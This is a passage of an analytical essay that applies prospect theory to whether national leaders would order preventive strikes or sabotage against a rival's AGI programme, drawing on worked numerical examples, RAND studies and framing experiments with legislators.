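When failure is only twice as bad as the loss they hope to avoid, loss-framed leaders accept worse odds than expected value justifies. This effect shrinks as failure gets worse, vanishes when failure is about four times as bad, and then reverses. It reverses because worse failures have to be less likely before anyone would risk them, and people give unlikely losses too much weight. In the bottom row of the table, a 1 per cent chance of failure gets a weight of almost 4 per cent. The curve of the value function partly offsets this by making a loss of 10,000 feel only 58 times as bad as a loss of 100. The gamble is still more than twice as unattractive as the sure loss, although the two have the same expected value.

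A real strike would carry both a risk of ordinary failure and a small risk of catastrophe. Suppose a missile strike has a 40 per cent chance of failing, with a loss of 200, and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a nuclear war, with a loss of 10,000. Its expected loss is 90, which is less than the sure loss of 100 from waiting. Under prospect theory with the 1992 estimates, the leader who counts from 0 would strike readily if there were no risk of nuclear war, since the strike would be worth −93 and waiting −129. Adding that risk raises the expected loss by only 10, but it lowers the value of the strike to −154, so the leader holds back. Striking minimises expected loss as long as the chance of nuclear war is below one in 500, but this leader would strike only if it were below about one in 2,100.

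This is the least certain of the theory's predictions. Tversky and Kahneman found that their weighting formula fitted well for probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent, and one in a thousand is far below that range. They also mention some evidence that people distort probabilities more when the possible outcomes are widely spaced, which would make a leader still more cautious about nuclear war. But a leader who ignores so small a chance again compares −93 with −129 and chooses to strike.

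Loss framing therefore favours attacks whose worst plausible result is only a few times as bad as the loss they are meant to prevent. A cyberattack on a data centre might meet that condition, but a missile strike on a nuclear-armed state does not, unless the leader ignores the risk of nuclear war or thinks a rival's dominance would be nearly as bad as the war itself.

### When the loss is not certain

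The example so far has assumed that waiting means certain defeat, but leaders will usually think the rival might fail, or might succeed without dominating anyone. Suppose that waiting brings only some chance of losing 100, and that a strike would halve that chance but double the loss. The two options then have the same expected value, whatever the chance is. Under prospect theory with the 1992 estimates, a leader prefers to strike only if the loss from waiting is at least about 90 per cent likely. At 80 per cent, waiting is worth −87 and striking −93, so the leader waits.

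Loss-framed leaders are even more cautious when the danger is smaller. The leaders who faced a 30 per cent chance of a rival's dominance could have halved it with a missile strike, at a direct loss of 5 and a 10 per cent risk of a war with a loss of 120. Their expected loss was 30 from waiting and 32 from striking. If war and dominance cannot both happen, prospect theory's formulas value waiting at −42 and striking at −50, so they favour restraint more clearly than expected value does.

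Loss framing would produce a strike here only if the leaders treated a 30 per cent danger as a certainty. The pseudocertainty effect suggests how they might. If they discuss only the scenario in which the rival succeeds, they may forget that it probably won't. Within that scenario, waiting means a sure loss of 100 and striking means an expected loss of 67, so even leaders with no special preference for risk could choose to strike. Their mistake would be to ignore the 70 per cent chance that the danger would never arrive.

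### Sabotage as insurance

When the danger is remote, a different part of the theory matters, which is that people overweight small probabilities. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of gaining an advantage that would mean a loss of 1,000 for the state, and a covert sabotage campaign would remove that chance entirely. The campaign brings a certain loss of 50 in money, exposed agents and damaged relations. The two options have the same expected value. On the 1992 estimates, though, doing nothing is worth −109 and the sabotage −70, because a 5 per cent chance gets a weight of 11 per cent. The leader would accept a certain loss of up to 83 to remove the danger. A government could therefore attack a rival's project out of caution, for the same reason that a family insures its house.

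Most of the appeal of sabotage depends on removing the danger completely. If sabotage brings a sure loss of 25 and only halves the chance of disaster, to 2.5 per cent, its expected value still equals that of doing nothing, but its prospect-theory value is −108, barely better than the −109 for inaction. The leader would accept a sure loss of only about 26 to halve the risk, compared with 83 to eliminate it. This is a serious problem for the analogy if, as MIRI argues, developers can recover from sabotage. The leader would have to believe, rightly or wrongly, that sabotage would end the danger for good.

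The sabotage might also provoke the rival. If it brings a certain loss of 40 and a 1 per cent chance of losing a further 1,000, its expected loss is still 50, but its value falls from −70 to −96. That is still better than doing nothing, though by a much smaller margin.

When the danger is very likely, leaders will no longer accept a certain loss larger than the expected one. To remove a 95 per cent chance of losing 1,000, the same leader would accept a certain loss of at most 831, well below the expected loss of 950. Loss framing thus suggests that leaders would choose sabotage with a certain loss but little risk while a rival's success seems remote, and would be more willing to launch a risky attack once it seems almost certain. Expected value predicts a similar escalation if the feared loss grows, so this sequence alone would not show that loss framing was responsible.

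### What other estimates change

All these figures use the median answers of 25 graduate students. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates of the theory's parameters from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. They left out loss aversion, which hardly matters here. For losses, their average curvature is equivalent to an exponent of 0.71 instead of 0.88, and they use a different weighting formula:

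$$w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}.$$

$\gamma$ measures how well people distinguish one probability from another and averages 0.68, where 1 would be perfect. $\delta$ raises or lowers the whole curve and averages 0.98, which is close to neutral. The last column of this table shows the results of using these averages in the same decisions.

| Question | Expected value | 1992 medians | 2025 averages |
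|---|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable chance of failure if it costs 200 | 50% | 64% | 67% |
| The same if it costs 1,000 | 10% | 6.6% | 11% |
| The same if it costs 10,000 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| How many times worse than the sure loss must failure be before leaders become cautious? | Does not apply | About 4 | About 26 |
| Most a leader would pay to remove a 5% chance of losing 1,000 | 50 | 83 | 49 |
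| How likely must a loss of 100 be before a leader prefers a strike that halves its chance and doubles its size? | Indifferent | 90% | 73% |

With either set of numbers, prospect theory predicts that leaders will take poor odds to escape a certain loss if failure is only about twice as bad. Its other predictions depend on which set is used. The reversal moves from four times the avoided loss to 26 times, and the excess demand for insurance disappears. In the missile example with one chance in a thousand of nuclear war, the leader who held back would now narrowly prefer to strike. These changes come mainly from the stronger curve. A loss of 1,000 feels 7.6 times as bad as a loss of 100 with an exponent of 0.88, but only 5.1 times as bad with 0.71, so a much worse failure adds less to the leader's reluctance.

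One reason to prefer the newer numbers is that a decision to strike or wait looks more like a choice between two options than like the lists of sure amounts used in the 1992 experiment. Imai and colleagues found that studies using such lists report much less curvature than studies in which people choose between two options. However, studies of outcomes other than money, such as health and time, also tend to find less curvature and less sensitivity to probabilities, and both would bring the reversal closer to the original fourfold figure. Imai and colleagues caution that these differences may have other causes, such as larger stakes.

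Averages from many studies may not describe any actual person. About a quarter of the published estimates for losses show no curve, or a curve in the opposite direction, which would make people more cautious. Imai and colleagues found that differences in method, country and participants explained only about half of the variation in curvature and a fifth of the variation in each weighting parameter. The averages are therefore a very weak basis for saying that a particular leader would tolerate a 64 per cent chance of failure but not 70.

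### Strikes that only buy time

In the examples so far, a successful strike fully restores the balance of power. More realistically, it would delay the rival and leave part of the loss in place. The next table varies how much of the loss remains after a successful strike, with the sure loss from waiting still at 100 and the loss from a failed strike still at 200.

| Loss that remains after a successful strike | Highest acceptable chance of failure under expected value | 1992 medians | 2025 averages |
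|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 67% |
| 50 | 33% | 34% | 33% |
| 80 | 17% | 10% | 11% |

If success removes only half of the loss, the extra willingness to strike disappears. If it removes only a fifth, loss-framed leaders are more cautious than leaders who maximize expected value. Even a successful strike would leave them with a loss of 80 instead of returning them to where they started, so they would be risking a much worse outcome for a slight improvement.

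This result hardly depends on which estimates one uses, unlike the reversal at catastrophic stakes. It also counts most heavily of these calculations against the claim that loss framing makes strikes likely, because even people who think an attack would work mostly expect it to delay a great power's project for months or years. The claim is stronger if leaders see a delay as a full escape from the loss, perhaps because they expect to overtake the rival in the meantime.

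### Odds that nobody knows

The formulas also need probabilities, and no intelligence agency could honestly report that a strike has a 64 per cent chance of failing. But people still depart from expected utility in the ways prospect theory describes when they have to judge the odds themselves. Tversky and Kahneman asked 156 money managers to choose between prizes that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. Sixty-eight per cent preferred a certain 25,000 dollars to an option that paid 75,000 if the index rose strongly, nothing if it rose a little less, and 25,000 otherwise. The researchers then removed the 25,000 that both options paid in the last case, so that neither was certain, and 77 per cent preferred the chance of 75,000. Under expected utility, removing a payment common to both options should not change anyone's preference, yet 53 per cent of the managers switched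 from the safer option to the riskier one.

These professionals favored certainty even though nobody had told them any odds. But their choices involved only gains. Decision weights also vary with the source of the uncertainty, so a general could give a failed raid a different weight than a student gives a losing lottery ticket. The 2025 averages come only from experiments with stated probabilities, so they don't show whether those weights differ.

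Vague odds make loss framing harder for an outsider to identify. In the example where failure means a loss of 200, a leader who puts the chance of failure at 40 per cent when it is really 60 will strike on expected value alone. An observer who knows the true odds could not tell this overconfidence from a willingness to gamble.

Even so, the weighting function makes eliminating a small chance of failure count for more than reducing a large one by the same amount. With the 1992 estimates, reducing the chance of failure from 60 to 40 per cent lowers its weight by 0.13, while reducing it from 20 per cent to zero lowers it by 0.26. Military planners may therefore have little influence on a loss-framed leader when they improve a doubtful plan, but a great deal when they promise that a plan cannot fail.

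### Putting a number on national survival

In the 1992 experiment, the students' attitudes to losses showed no clear tendency to change with the size of the stake, within the small range tested. This gives some support for calculating with ratios, but a result from stakes of 400 dollars is weak evidence about decisions that could determine the fate of a country.

A deeper objection is that national losses may have no natural units. O'Neill (1998) argued in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* that terms like "risk-seeking" have a definite meaning only if the outcomes lie on an interval scale, where equal differences represent equal amounts of something. Money, deaths and unemployment lie on such a scale. The results of a war or an alliance usually don't, because they combine many goals with no common measure. So it is unclear what it would mean for a failed strike to be twice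 as bad as a rival's dominance.

The difficulty goes beyond a lack of data, because whether a choice counts as risk-seeking depends on how the analyst values the outcomes. Writers had called Britain and France risk-acceptant for intervening at Suez, and Eisenhower cautious for staying out. O'Neill replied that choosing the more uncertain option doesn't show a taste for risk, since a cautious person will also choose it if it is good enough. In the opening example, the strike is a neutral gamble only because failure is valued at −200. An analyst who valued failure at −150 would say that the strike had the better expected value and that any sensible leader would order it, while one who valued it at −300 would call the same order reckless. Even when outcomes can be measured in units, the choice of unit can change the verdict. O'Neill describes an investor who, in the same decision, is risk-seeking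 about the interest rate and risk-averse about the final sum.

O'Neill proposed other definitions that do not need such a scale, including one based on how people value several benefits received together, and showed that the usual claim about gains and losses can be restated in those terms. These definitions would not justify figures like 64 per cent, which depend on the numbers assigned to the outcomes.

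His objection does not apply to one prediction, which concerns the earlier choice between a chance of the rival's dominance and half that chance of a failed strike. Under expected utility, a leader who prefers the strike when dominance is otherwise certain must also prefer it when dominance is only 60 per cent likely. Lowering both probabilities in proportion cannot change which option is better, whatever values one gives to dominance and failure. Prospect theory, with either set of estimates, predicts that many leaders would strike in the first case and wait in the second. Evidence that leaders attack when defeat looks certain, but hold back when both probabilities are lower in the same proportion, would therefore support the theory without anyone having to say how bad defeat is.

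## Whether leaders would see a rival's AGI as a loss

In the worked example, the leader struck when judging outcomes against the present balance of power, but waited after accepting the rival's dominance. Prospect theory's formulas don't specify which reference point a real head of government would use. The argument that loss framing makes strikes more likely therefore requires evidence that leaders would see a rival's AGI as a loss. It also requires evidence that they would consider that loss likely, because people gamble mostly to escape likely losses.

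### Four possible reference points

People usually judge gains and losses against the status quo, but Kahneman and Tversky noted exceptions in 1979. An unexpected tax deduction from a pay cheque feels like a loss, even though the worker has more money than the day before, because they expected the full amount. Aspirations can also make a gain feel like a loss, as when an athlete who set out to win is miserable with a silver medal. People may also keep comparing their situation with one they no longer have. Kahneman and Tversky observed that someone who has not made peace with a loss is likely to accept gambles they would otherwise refuse.

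A rival's AGI looks different from each of these reference points, and the answer also depends on whether the state is ahead or behind.

| Reference point | Leading state, if its rival overtakes it | Trailing state, if its rival pulls away |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | A loss of its lead | A loss if it becomes weaker or less secure than it is today |
| Expectation | A loss if it expected to stay ahead | Little or no loss if it expected to come second |
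| Aspiration | A loss if it wanted to dominate, perhaps none if it only wanted to be safe | A loss if it wanted to win, even if it keeps everything it has |
| Past position | Matters only once the lead has gone | A loss if it once led and still hopes to lead again |

If a state is ahead in AI, its leaders would almost certainly see being overtaken as a loss, because they have the lead and both expect and want to keep it.

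It is harder to judge whether a trailing state would see a rival's AGI as a loss. If it hoped to build AGI first and fails, it has missed a gain, which is not a loss when measured from the status quo. If the rival's AGI also leaves it less secure than it is today, that is a loss. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention the possibility that AI-driven growth would largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. A trailing state might then have better medicine and higher incomes than before, but much less power relative to its rival. Whether its leaders saw a gain or a loss would depend on whether they judged by prosperity or by power. Governments that already plan for war with each other will probably judge by power.

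The trailing state may also fear for its survival. Patell and Guest use "trampling" to mean undermining a country's survival through an AI-enabled advantage. This fear can justify a strike even without loss framing. Suppose the rival's dominance would be a certain loss of 100, and a failed strike would raise the loss only to 120, because leaders who expect to lose their country anyway have little left to lose. A leader who maximised expected value would then strike even if the chance of failure were as high as 83 per cent. On the 1992 estimates, a loss-framed leader would accept about 95 per cent. Both would order a strike that would probably fail, and loss framing would change the decision only if the chance of failure were between about 83 and 95 per cent.

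Leaders might see a rival's AGI as just as much of a national loss if a private company built it. Patell and Guest cite research suggesting that foreign observers do not distinguish between private and state AI projects. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

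### Adapting to gains and losses

The political scientists Robert Jervis and Jack Levy, who brought prospect theory into the study of foreign policy, argue that people adjust quickly to gains and slowly to losses. People soon regard something they have acquired as theirs and would feel giving it up as a loss, but after losing something they keep comparing their position to when they had it. When one state takes territory from another, both governments can therefore believe they are on the defensive, one protecting the territory and the other recovering it, and any compromise looks like a loss to at least one of them.

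The same could happen with a lead in AI. If China overtook the United States, American leaders would probably keep comparing their position with their former lead, while Chinese leaders would soon see their new lead as normal. Each side would then see the other's next advance as a loss.

But Jervis and Levy's claim concerns changes that have already happened, and a preventive strike comes before the change it is meant to stop. Before anyone has AGI, the claim applies mainly to the American lead, which Washington has had time to get used to. China has no comparable lead to recover, but its leaders might judge losses against a broader reference point. They describe the country's rise as a national rejuvenation after a century of humiliation by foreign powers, so they could see subordination to an AGI-armed America as a loss that returns China to that century. It is also plausible that they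 have trailed in advanced chips for so long that second place in AI already seems normal to them, in which case they may not see an American AGI as a loss.

### A loss that is still in the future

A leader who considers a strike has to weigh losses that would begin at once against a defeat that may be years away. Streich and Levy (2007) complained in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice* that political scientists had done little to study this kind of trade-off beyond borrowing the standard economic model. In that model, each year of delay reduces an outcome's weight by the same proportion. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a loss of 100 five years from now counts as 78 today, and at 20 per cent it counts as 40. If a strike would cause a loss of 50 now and was sure to prevent the later one, only a leader with the lower rate would order it.

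Streich and Levy also describe ways real people depart from the model. For example, people's discount rates decline with distance, so they care a great deal about the difference between this month and next but very little about that between the ninth year and the tenth. A danger can therefore seem tolerable for a long time and then suddenly become urgent as it approaches, even if nobody has changed their estimate of when it will arrive. Political terms add to the temptation to wait, because a president with a year left in office would be blamed for a war but would leave the consequences of inaction to a successor.

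People also tend to discount future losses less steeply than future gains. In *Temporal Discounting of Losses*, Hardisty examined this difference for money, health and the environment, and investigated whether it arises because people dread bad events more intensely than they look forward to good ones. Leaders who dread a rival's AGI might want to settle the matter early. However, people usually discount large gains less steeply than small ones, and Hardisty found that this difference disappears or reverses for losses. Leaders therefore might not give much weight to a distant strategic defeat, even a very large one.

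Delay also leaves room for doubt, which matters even more for loss framing. Patell and Guest list three things America's adversaries might be unsure about: whether AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use one to trample them. If Chinese leaders were 80 per cent confident of each, given the ones before it, they would put the chance of all three at about 51 per cent. At 90 per cent confidence in each, the chance would be 73 per cent.

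These figures are low compared with those at which prospect theory predicts a strike. In the earlier example, a strike that halved the chance of a loss but doubled its size appealed to loss-framed leaders only when the loss was at least 90 per cent likely on the 1992 estimates, or 73 per cent on the 2025 averages. To reach 90 per cent overall, Chinese leaders would need to be almost 97 per cent sure of each of the three propositions. They may also expect to catch up later, and so see even a certain defeat as temporary.

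Rendall and colleagues think policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This complacency may make preventive war less likely, but they regard it as dangerous because it also leads governments to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI. They would expect preventive war to become more likely if it became evident that a rival's leading systems were improving themselves in an intelligence explosion.

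RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of a paper on the geopolitical risks of the AGI race, allows that uncertainty about what AGI will do could affect leaders in either of two ways. It might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or it might discourage them from taking great risks while the size and nearness of the danger are unclear. Prospect theory mostly predicts the second, because people are much less willing to gamble to avoid a doubtful loss than a certain one. The exception is leaders who have stopped considering scenarios in which the danger never arrives.

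### Preserving a monopoly or preventing one

RAND has published a detailed study of when governments would attack to stop such a shift in power. Burdette and Demelash released it as a working paper in May 2025, and a later version appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, his newsletter on AI research, quotes from the study:

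1. the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
2. how effective the available preventive strategies would be
3. how much those strategies would cost
4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including conflict in the form of extreme demands once the rival is stronger

All four variables fit into the expected-value rule, and none of them is a reference point. The expected shift and the likelihood of conflict determine how dangerous waiting is for the leaders. The other two determine how much of that danger a strike would remove and what drawbacks it would have.

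The researchers applied the framework to three scenarios for preventive action and judged that war was unlikely in absolute terms. They found that an attack was most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. Even leaders who expected power to shift irrevocably to enemies bent on destroying them would attack only if they believed force could prevent the shift without starting a general war that might be just as fatal. An attack is less likely if AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because states that are behind have time to catch up.

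The study's most surprising result is that a state seems more likely to use force to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The working paper made this claim about preventive war, and the later version made it about preventive attacks, a broader category.

Prospect theory suggests that a state that had acquired AGI would adapt quickly to its new position, as Jervis and Levy would predict, and would then see a rival's AGI as the loss of something it owned. A state without AGI would only be missing out on a gain.

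The trailing state also has something to lose. A rival's monopoly on AGI could take it from rough equality to subordination, whereas the end of a monopoly might only return its holder to rough equality. If both governments measure from the present balance of power, both see a loss, and the trailing state's is probably more serious. Loss framing produces the asymmetry between them only if the trailing state sees AGI as a missed gain.

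The four variables explain the result more simply. A state that already had AGI could use it to find targets, break into networks and defend itself against retaliation, so its attack would be more effective and less harmful to itself. It would also know from experience what AGI could do, while a trailing state would have to guess. Leaders who weighed gains and losses equally would respond to these advantages too.

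Loss framing could still widen the gap. In the earlier calculations, loss-framed leaders had no extra willingness to strike when success would remove only half of the loss. A monopolist strong enough to wreck a weaker rival's programme could remove the whole loss it feared, while a trailing state that damaged a few American data centres would only delay its loss. A war game could test this by giving some teams an AGI monopoly that didn't help them attack or defend. If those teams were still much quicker to strike than the teams without AGI, military advantage could not be the reason.

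### If AGI arrives gradually

The scenarios so far assume that leaders will at some point recognise that they are about to lose. The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr doubts this in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, probably more slowly than its keenest advocates expect. Progress will also be uneven, because fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for more intelligence to bring proportionate results. Even where AI does help, people will need years to validate discoveries and manufacture products. On his account, no state would ever suddenly gain an advantage in every field, so no single moment would prompt a rival to attack.

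This is a serious problem for the loss-framing argument. A long series of small setbacks gives leaders time to adapt, and no single setback is worth a war. Leaders also don't face the choice that prospect theory treats as most dangerous, between a near-certain large loss now and a gamble that might avoid it. Delaney thinks China would expect to lose badly if it fell far enough behind, but agrees that there is no discrete threshold and that the size of the gap is what matters.

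But Jervis and Levy's own claim suggests that gradual progress by a rival may not keep leaders calm. Suppose that progress lowers a state's relative power by 5 points every quarter. Leaders who adapt at once never see themselves as more than 5 points down, while leaders whose reference point lags two years behind events see a loss of 40. Slow adaptation can therefore make a gradual decline feel like one large loss, and one more small setback might then be enough to make a leader act. The effect of gradual progress depends on how fast leaders adjust to falling behind, which nobody has measured.

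In her paper for the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Sarah Kreps argues that a slow, ambiguous transition to AGI also raises the risk of miscalculation, and that a faster one could make relations between the great powers more stable. Prospect theory does not settle her disagreement with Mazarr. Ambiguity makes a loss seem less certain, so leaders have less reason to gamble to avoid it, but it also makes it easier for a government to believe wrongly that its rival is about to win.

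Mazarr accepts that perceptions will be at least as important as reality. If leaders believed that an advantage would arrive quickly and be nearly total, he thinks they might be tempted to sabotage each other's AI industries. But he expects the gradual pace of change to be obvious enough to restrain them.

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems can't be counted like planes or missiles and that assessments of what they can do are often wrong, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead. Steady progress can also seem sudden to a president who hears little about AI for six months and then receives an alarming briefing on a rival's new system, even if engineers saw it coming for a year. CNAS divides the race into four phases, including one in which a state is on the cusp of AGI, but warns that the phases might blur together if AGI's arrival is neither discrete nor observable.

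### How American and Chinese officials describe the race

American leaders talk about AI as a lead they could lose. In July 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead "substantially" and would keep it that way (IANS, *US Ahead of China in AI*, 2026). In September he resisted calls for the industry to slow down and said that he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). Members of Congress use similar language. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks were worried that China was eroding America's lead (Quaggin, *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, 2026).

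These remarks are good evidence about the American reference point. Trump speaks of keeping the lead, which suggests that he measures gains and losses from the status quo and would see a Chinese AGI as a loss. But the remarks are also political speech, and a politician may talk of losing a race only because it helps win an argument about regulation.

They do not show that American leaders are in the domain of losses. Someone who is ahead and expects to stay there is at the reference point and faces a possible future loss. People in that position are usually cautious, because loss aversion makes them reluctant to gamble with what they have. Prospect theory therefore predicts that American leaders would spend heavily on protecting their lead long before they would bomb anything. For that to change, they would have to believe that they would almost certainly lose the lead.

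An exercise at RAND gives some idea of how American decision-makers might react to a closer race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which participants discussed an AGI crisis with someone playing the National Security Advisor. Those who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain an advantage advocated a more aggressive response. This confirms that beliefs about AGI matter, but the expected-value rule also predicts this response, since those participants had more to fear from coming second.

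Chinese officials seem to describe the contest differently. According to Mazarr, most reports on their views agree that, for now, they do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They treat the competition as gradual, think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and expect open-source models to bring long-term influence abroad. CNAS concludes that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and might never become one. An essay in American Affairs similarly contrasts the American idea of a sprint to AGI with how senior Chinese figures discuss the technology's potential. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

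If these accounts are right, Chinese leaders do not currently expect the loss that would lead them to gamble. This conclusion is tentative because it rests largely on public documents and on what Chinese experts choose to say, and a government that felt desperate would have good reasons to hide it.

China's calm also depends on what its leaders think the race is about. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, the China analyst Kyle Chan said that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only computing power and the race to AGI mattered. He compared the 650 billion dollars that the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend in 2026 with the roughly 53 billion that Alibaba planned to invest over three years. Chinese leaders who see AI as a long contest over applications can look at those figures without alarm. If they came to believe that the first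 state to build AGI would dominate the others, they would conclude from the same figures that they were probably going to lose.

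## Experiments and data on politicians, advisers and groups

If leaders came to expect almost certain defeat in the AI race, prospect theory predicts that many of them would accept worse odds than expected value justifies. That prediction rests mostly on experiments in which students chose between imaginary lotteries. Heads of government are older, have spent years competing for office and usually decide after hearing from advisers. Researchers cannot randomly assign them to gains or losses and observe which of them go to war, so the nearest evidence comes from legislators who agreed to answer survey questions, groups assembled for experiments and records of trade disputes.

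### Legislators and the disease problem

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave the disease problem to 154 legislators and 1,557 citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Each person read a version that described the two programmes' outcomes as either lives saved or lives lost. Among legislators, 41 per cent chose the gamble in the lives-saved version and 80 per cent in the lives-lost version. Among citizens, the figures were 36 and 71 per cent. The difference was 39 percentage points for legislators and 35 for citizens, so winning an election does not seem to prevent the framing effect.

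Some of the national samples were small or unrepresentative. *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* lists only 29 Israeli legislators, and their shift from 53 to 69 per cent could easily be chance. In Canada, the New Democrats, an opposition party, made up half the sample but a third of parliament, while the governing Conservatives, who were closer to real decisions, were badly under-represented. The researchers also varied how accountable the legislators would be for their choice. The share who gambled fell from 60 to 54 per cent when accountability was greater, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

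Weinberg (2023), in *Feelings of trust, distrust and risky decision-making in political office*, found a still larger effect among members of parliament in Britain, Canada and South Africa. Of the 124 who answered this question, 12 per cent chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of lives saved, and 58 per cent when they were described in terms of lives lost. About three-fifths of the full sample of 128 had served on their party's front bench, as ministers or senior spokespeople, so many had been closer to executive decisions than an ordinary legislator. But only 6 to 15 per cent of those invited in each country took part, and they answered about ten months into the COVID-19 pandemic, which Weinberg notes may have made them unusually sensitive to a question about deaths from disease.

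*Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* (Sheffer and Loewen, 2018) found that the wording also changed the choices of 440 local politicians in the United States.

Other researchers agree that politicians respond to losses as prospect theory predicts, but think the response is weaker than in other people. Linde and Vis (*Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, 2017) reached this conclusion from an experiment with 46 Dutch members of parliament, who made some of their choices for real rewards. Fatas and colleagues (*How politicians make decisions under risk*) found the same with 32 Spanish politicians, who gambled less on losses than students did and were less cautious about gains. Both samples are very small. Vis and Stolwijk (*In ‘A League of Their Own?’*) asked a larger sample, local politicians from 27 Dutch municipalities, to choose between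 a guaranteed amount and a lottery. The table compares the studies whose effects can be put in percentage points.

| Study | Politicians | Comparison group | Politicians' shift towards the gamble | Comparison group's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffer and colleagues | 154 legislators, three countries | 1,557 citizens | 39 points | 35 points |
| Weinberg | 124 legislators, three countries | None | 46 points | None |
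| Vis and Stolwijk | 211 Dutch local politicians | 260 students | 17 points | 33 points |

Part of the disagreement may come from the comparison groups. Legislators responded much like a representative sample of citizens, while Dutch councillors were more restrained than university students. The first two studies also used choices about lives, whereas the third used a choice between a certain amount and a lottery. All three found a shift in the predicted direction, but its size is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

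Vis and Stolwijk also report that the Dutch members of parliament in the earlier experiment distorted probabilities less than other people do. This matters for a strike because most of the willingness to gamble on losses comes from the probability weights. On the 1992 estimates, a leader would accept up to a 64 per cent chance of losing 200 to escape a sure loss of 100. A leader with the same curved value function who weighted probabilities in proportion would accept only up to 54 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent at which the expected losses are equal. With the stronger curve in the 2025 averages, this second leader's limit would be 61 per cent.

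Leaders who did not distort probabilities would also be less cautious about catastrophe. When failure means a loss of 10,000, a leader with the 1992 weights would accept at most a 0.3 per cent chance of it. Without the distortion, the same leader would accept up to 1.7 per cent, whereas one who maximised expected value would stop at 1 per cent. If politicians distort probabilities less than students do, they may be less willing to gamble at bad odds when failure would be ordinary, but more willing to run a small risk of nuclear war.

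The political scientist Joshua Kertzer pooled experiments in which researchers gave the same treatment to ordinary people and to elites, including politicians, soldiers and government officials. According to Vis and Stolwijk's summary of his meta-analysis, the effects on the two groups were very similar and usually did not differ significantly in size. Elites differed mostly in their attitudes, largely because they were older, better educated and more often male. This is the broadest evidence that laboratory findings carry over to people with power. However, elite samples tend to be small, so these comparisons can easily miss real differences between the groups.

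Politicians may also take more risks than other people, whether they face gains or losses. Heß, von Scheve and colleagues (2013), in *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population*, surveyed members of the Bundestag in 2011 and found them far more willing to take risks than average, and even more willing than the self-employed. The legislators in the study by Sheffer and colleagues gambled slightly more than citizens under both the gain and loss wordings, though the margins of error overlap. A leader with a general taste for risk might order a doubtful strike without feeling any loss, and an observer could easily mistake that for an effect of loss framing.

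### When the stakes are political

The disease problem changes only how two programmes are described. A leader facing a rival's AGI would instead have seen events turn out worse than hoped. Two of Weinberg's other questions come closer to that situation.

In one scenario, the legislators learned that their party was doing better or worse in the polls than expected. They then decided whether to go on television to support a new protest movement, knowing that doing so was equally likely to raise or lower the party's standing. In the other, unemployment and the budget deficit were better or worse than expected, and the legislators could vote for economic measures that were equally likely to help or hurt. Both have the same structure as the strike example, in which a leader below the reference point can stay there or accept an even chance of recovering or falling further.

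Loss framing had little effect here. The share who gambled rose from 47 to 55 per cent in the television question and from 33 to 38 per cent in the economic one, but neither difference was significant. Linde and Vis had found the same contrast, with a clear effect for the disease problem but not for scenarios about votes. Of the experimental results, this one most weakens the claim that leaders who fall behind will gamble, because losing an AI race is much more like slipping in the polls than like reading a reworded disease problem.

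This result isn't conclusive, though. With about 60 legislators in each group, the data are compatible with effects as large as 26 and 22 points, as well as with no effect. The economic measures also required legislators to defy their party's instructions, and several said they answered as they did because they followed the party. A head of government deciding on a strike has no such instructions to follow. Many legislators also seem to have found the television question confusing.

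Weinberg's classification of political risks is another reason to hesitate. He groups an executive decision to go to war with the disease problem, because both may have drastic consequences for other people and leave the politician plainly responsible. On that view, the large effect for the disease problem would be the better guide to a strike, though the classification is theoretical and none of his questions involved a war. The political scientist William Boettcher ran framing experiments on foreign policy and found weaker effects than the original questions had produced.

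Linde and Vis also concluded from their political scenarios that votes influence a politician's reference point more than policy does. If so, the national balance of power may be a poor guide to whether a leader is in the domain of losses. An American president whose country led in AI but whose party faced defeat at the next election could be in that domain, while one who was popular at home might feel little need to gamble even as the national lead shrank. Sheffer and Loewen found that accountability affected the risk preferences of local politicians who intended to run again. These results are hard to apply to China, whose leaders do not face competitive elections but can still lose their positions.

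A government whose warning has failed has already committed money and prestige to the threat, so deciding whether to strike may resemble deciding whether to keep investing in a failing policy. In a later round of interviews, Sheffer and colleagues asked 382 legislators whether to put another 100 million dollars into a small-business loan programme that had returned less than promised. Eighty-four per cent were in favour, compared with 71 per cent of citizens. The researchers interpret the difference as a stronger tendency among legislators to escalate a commitment.

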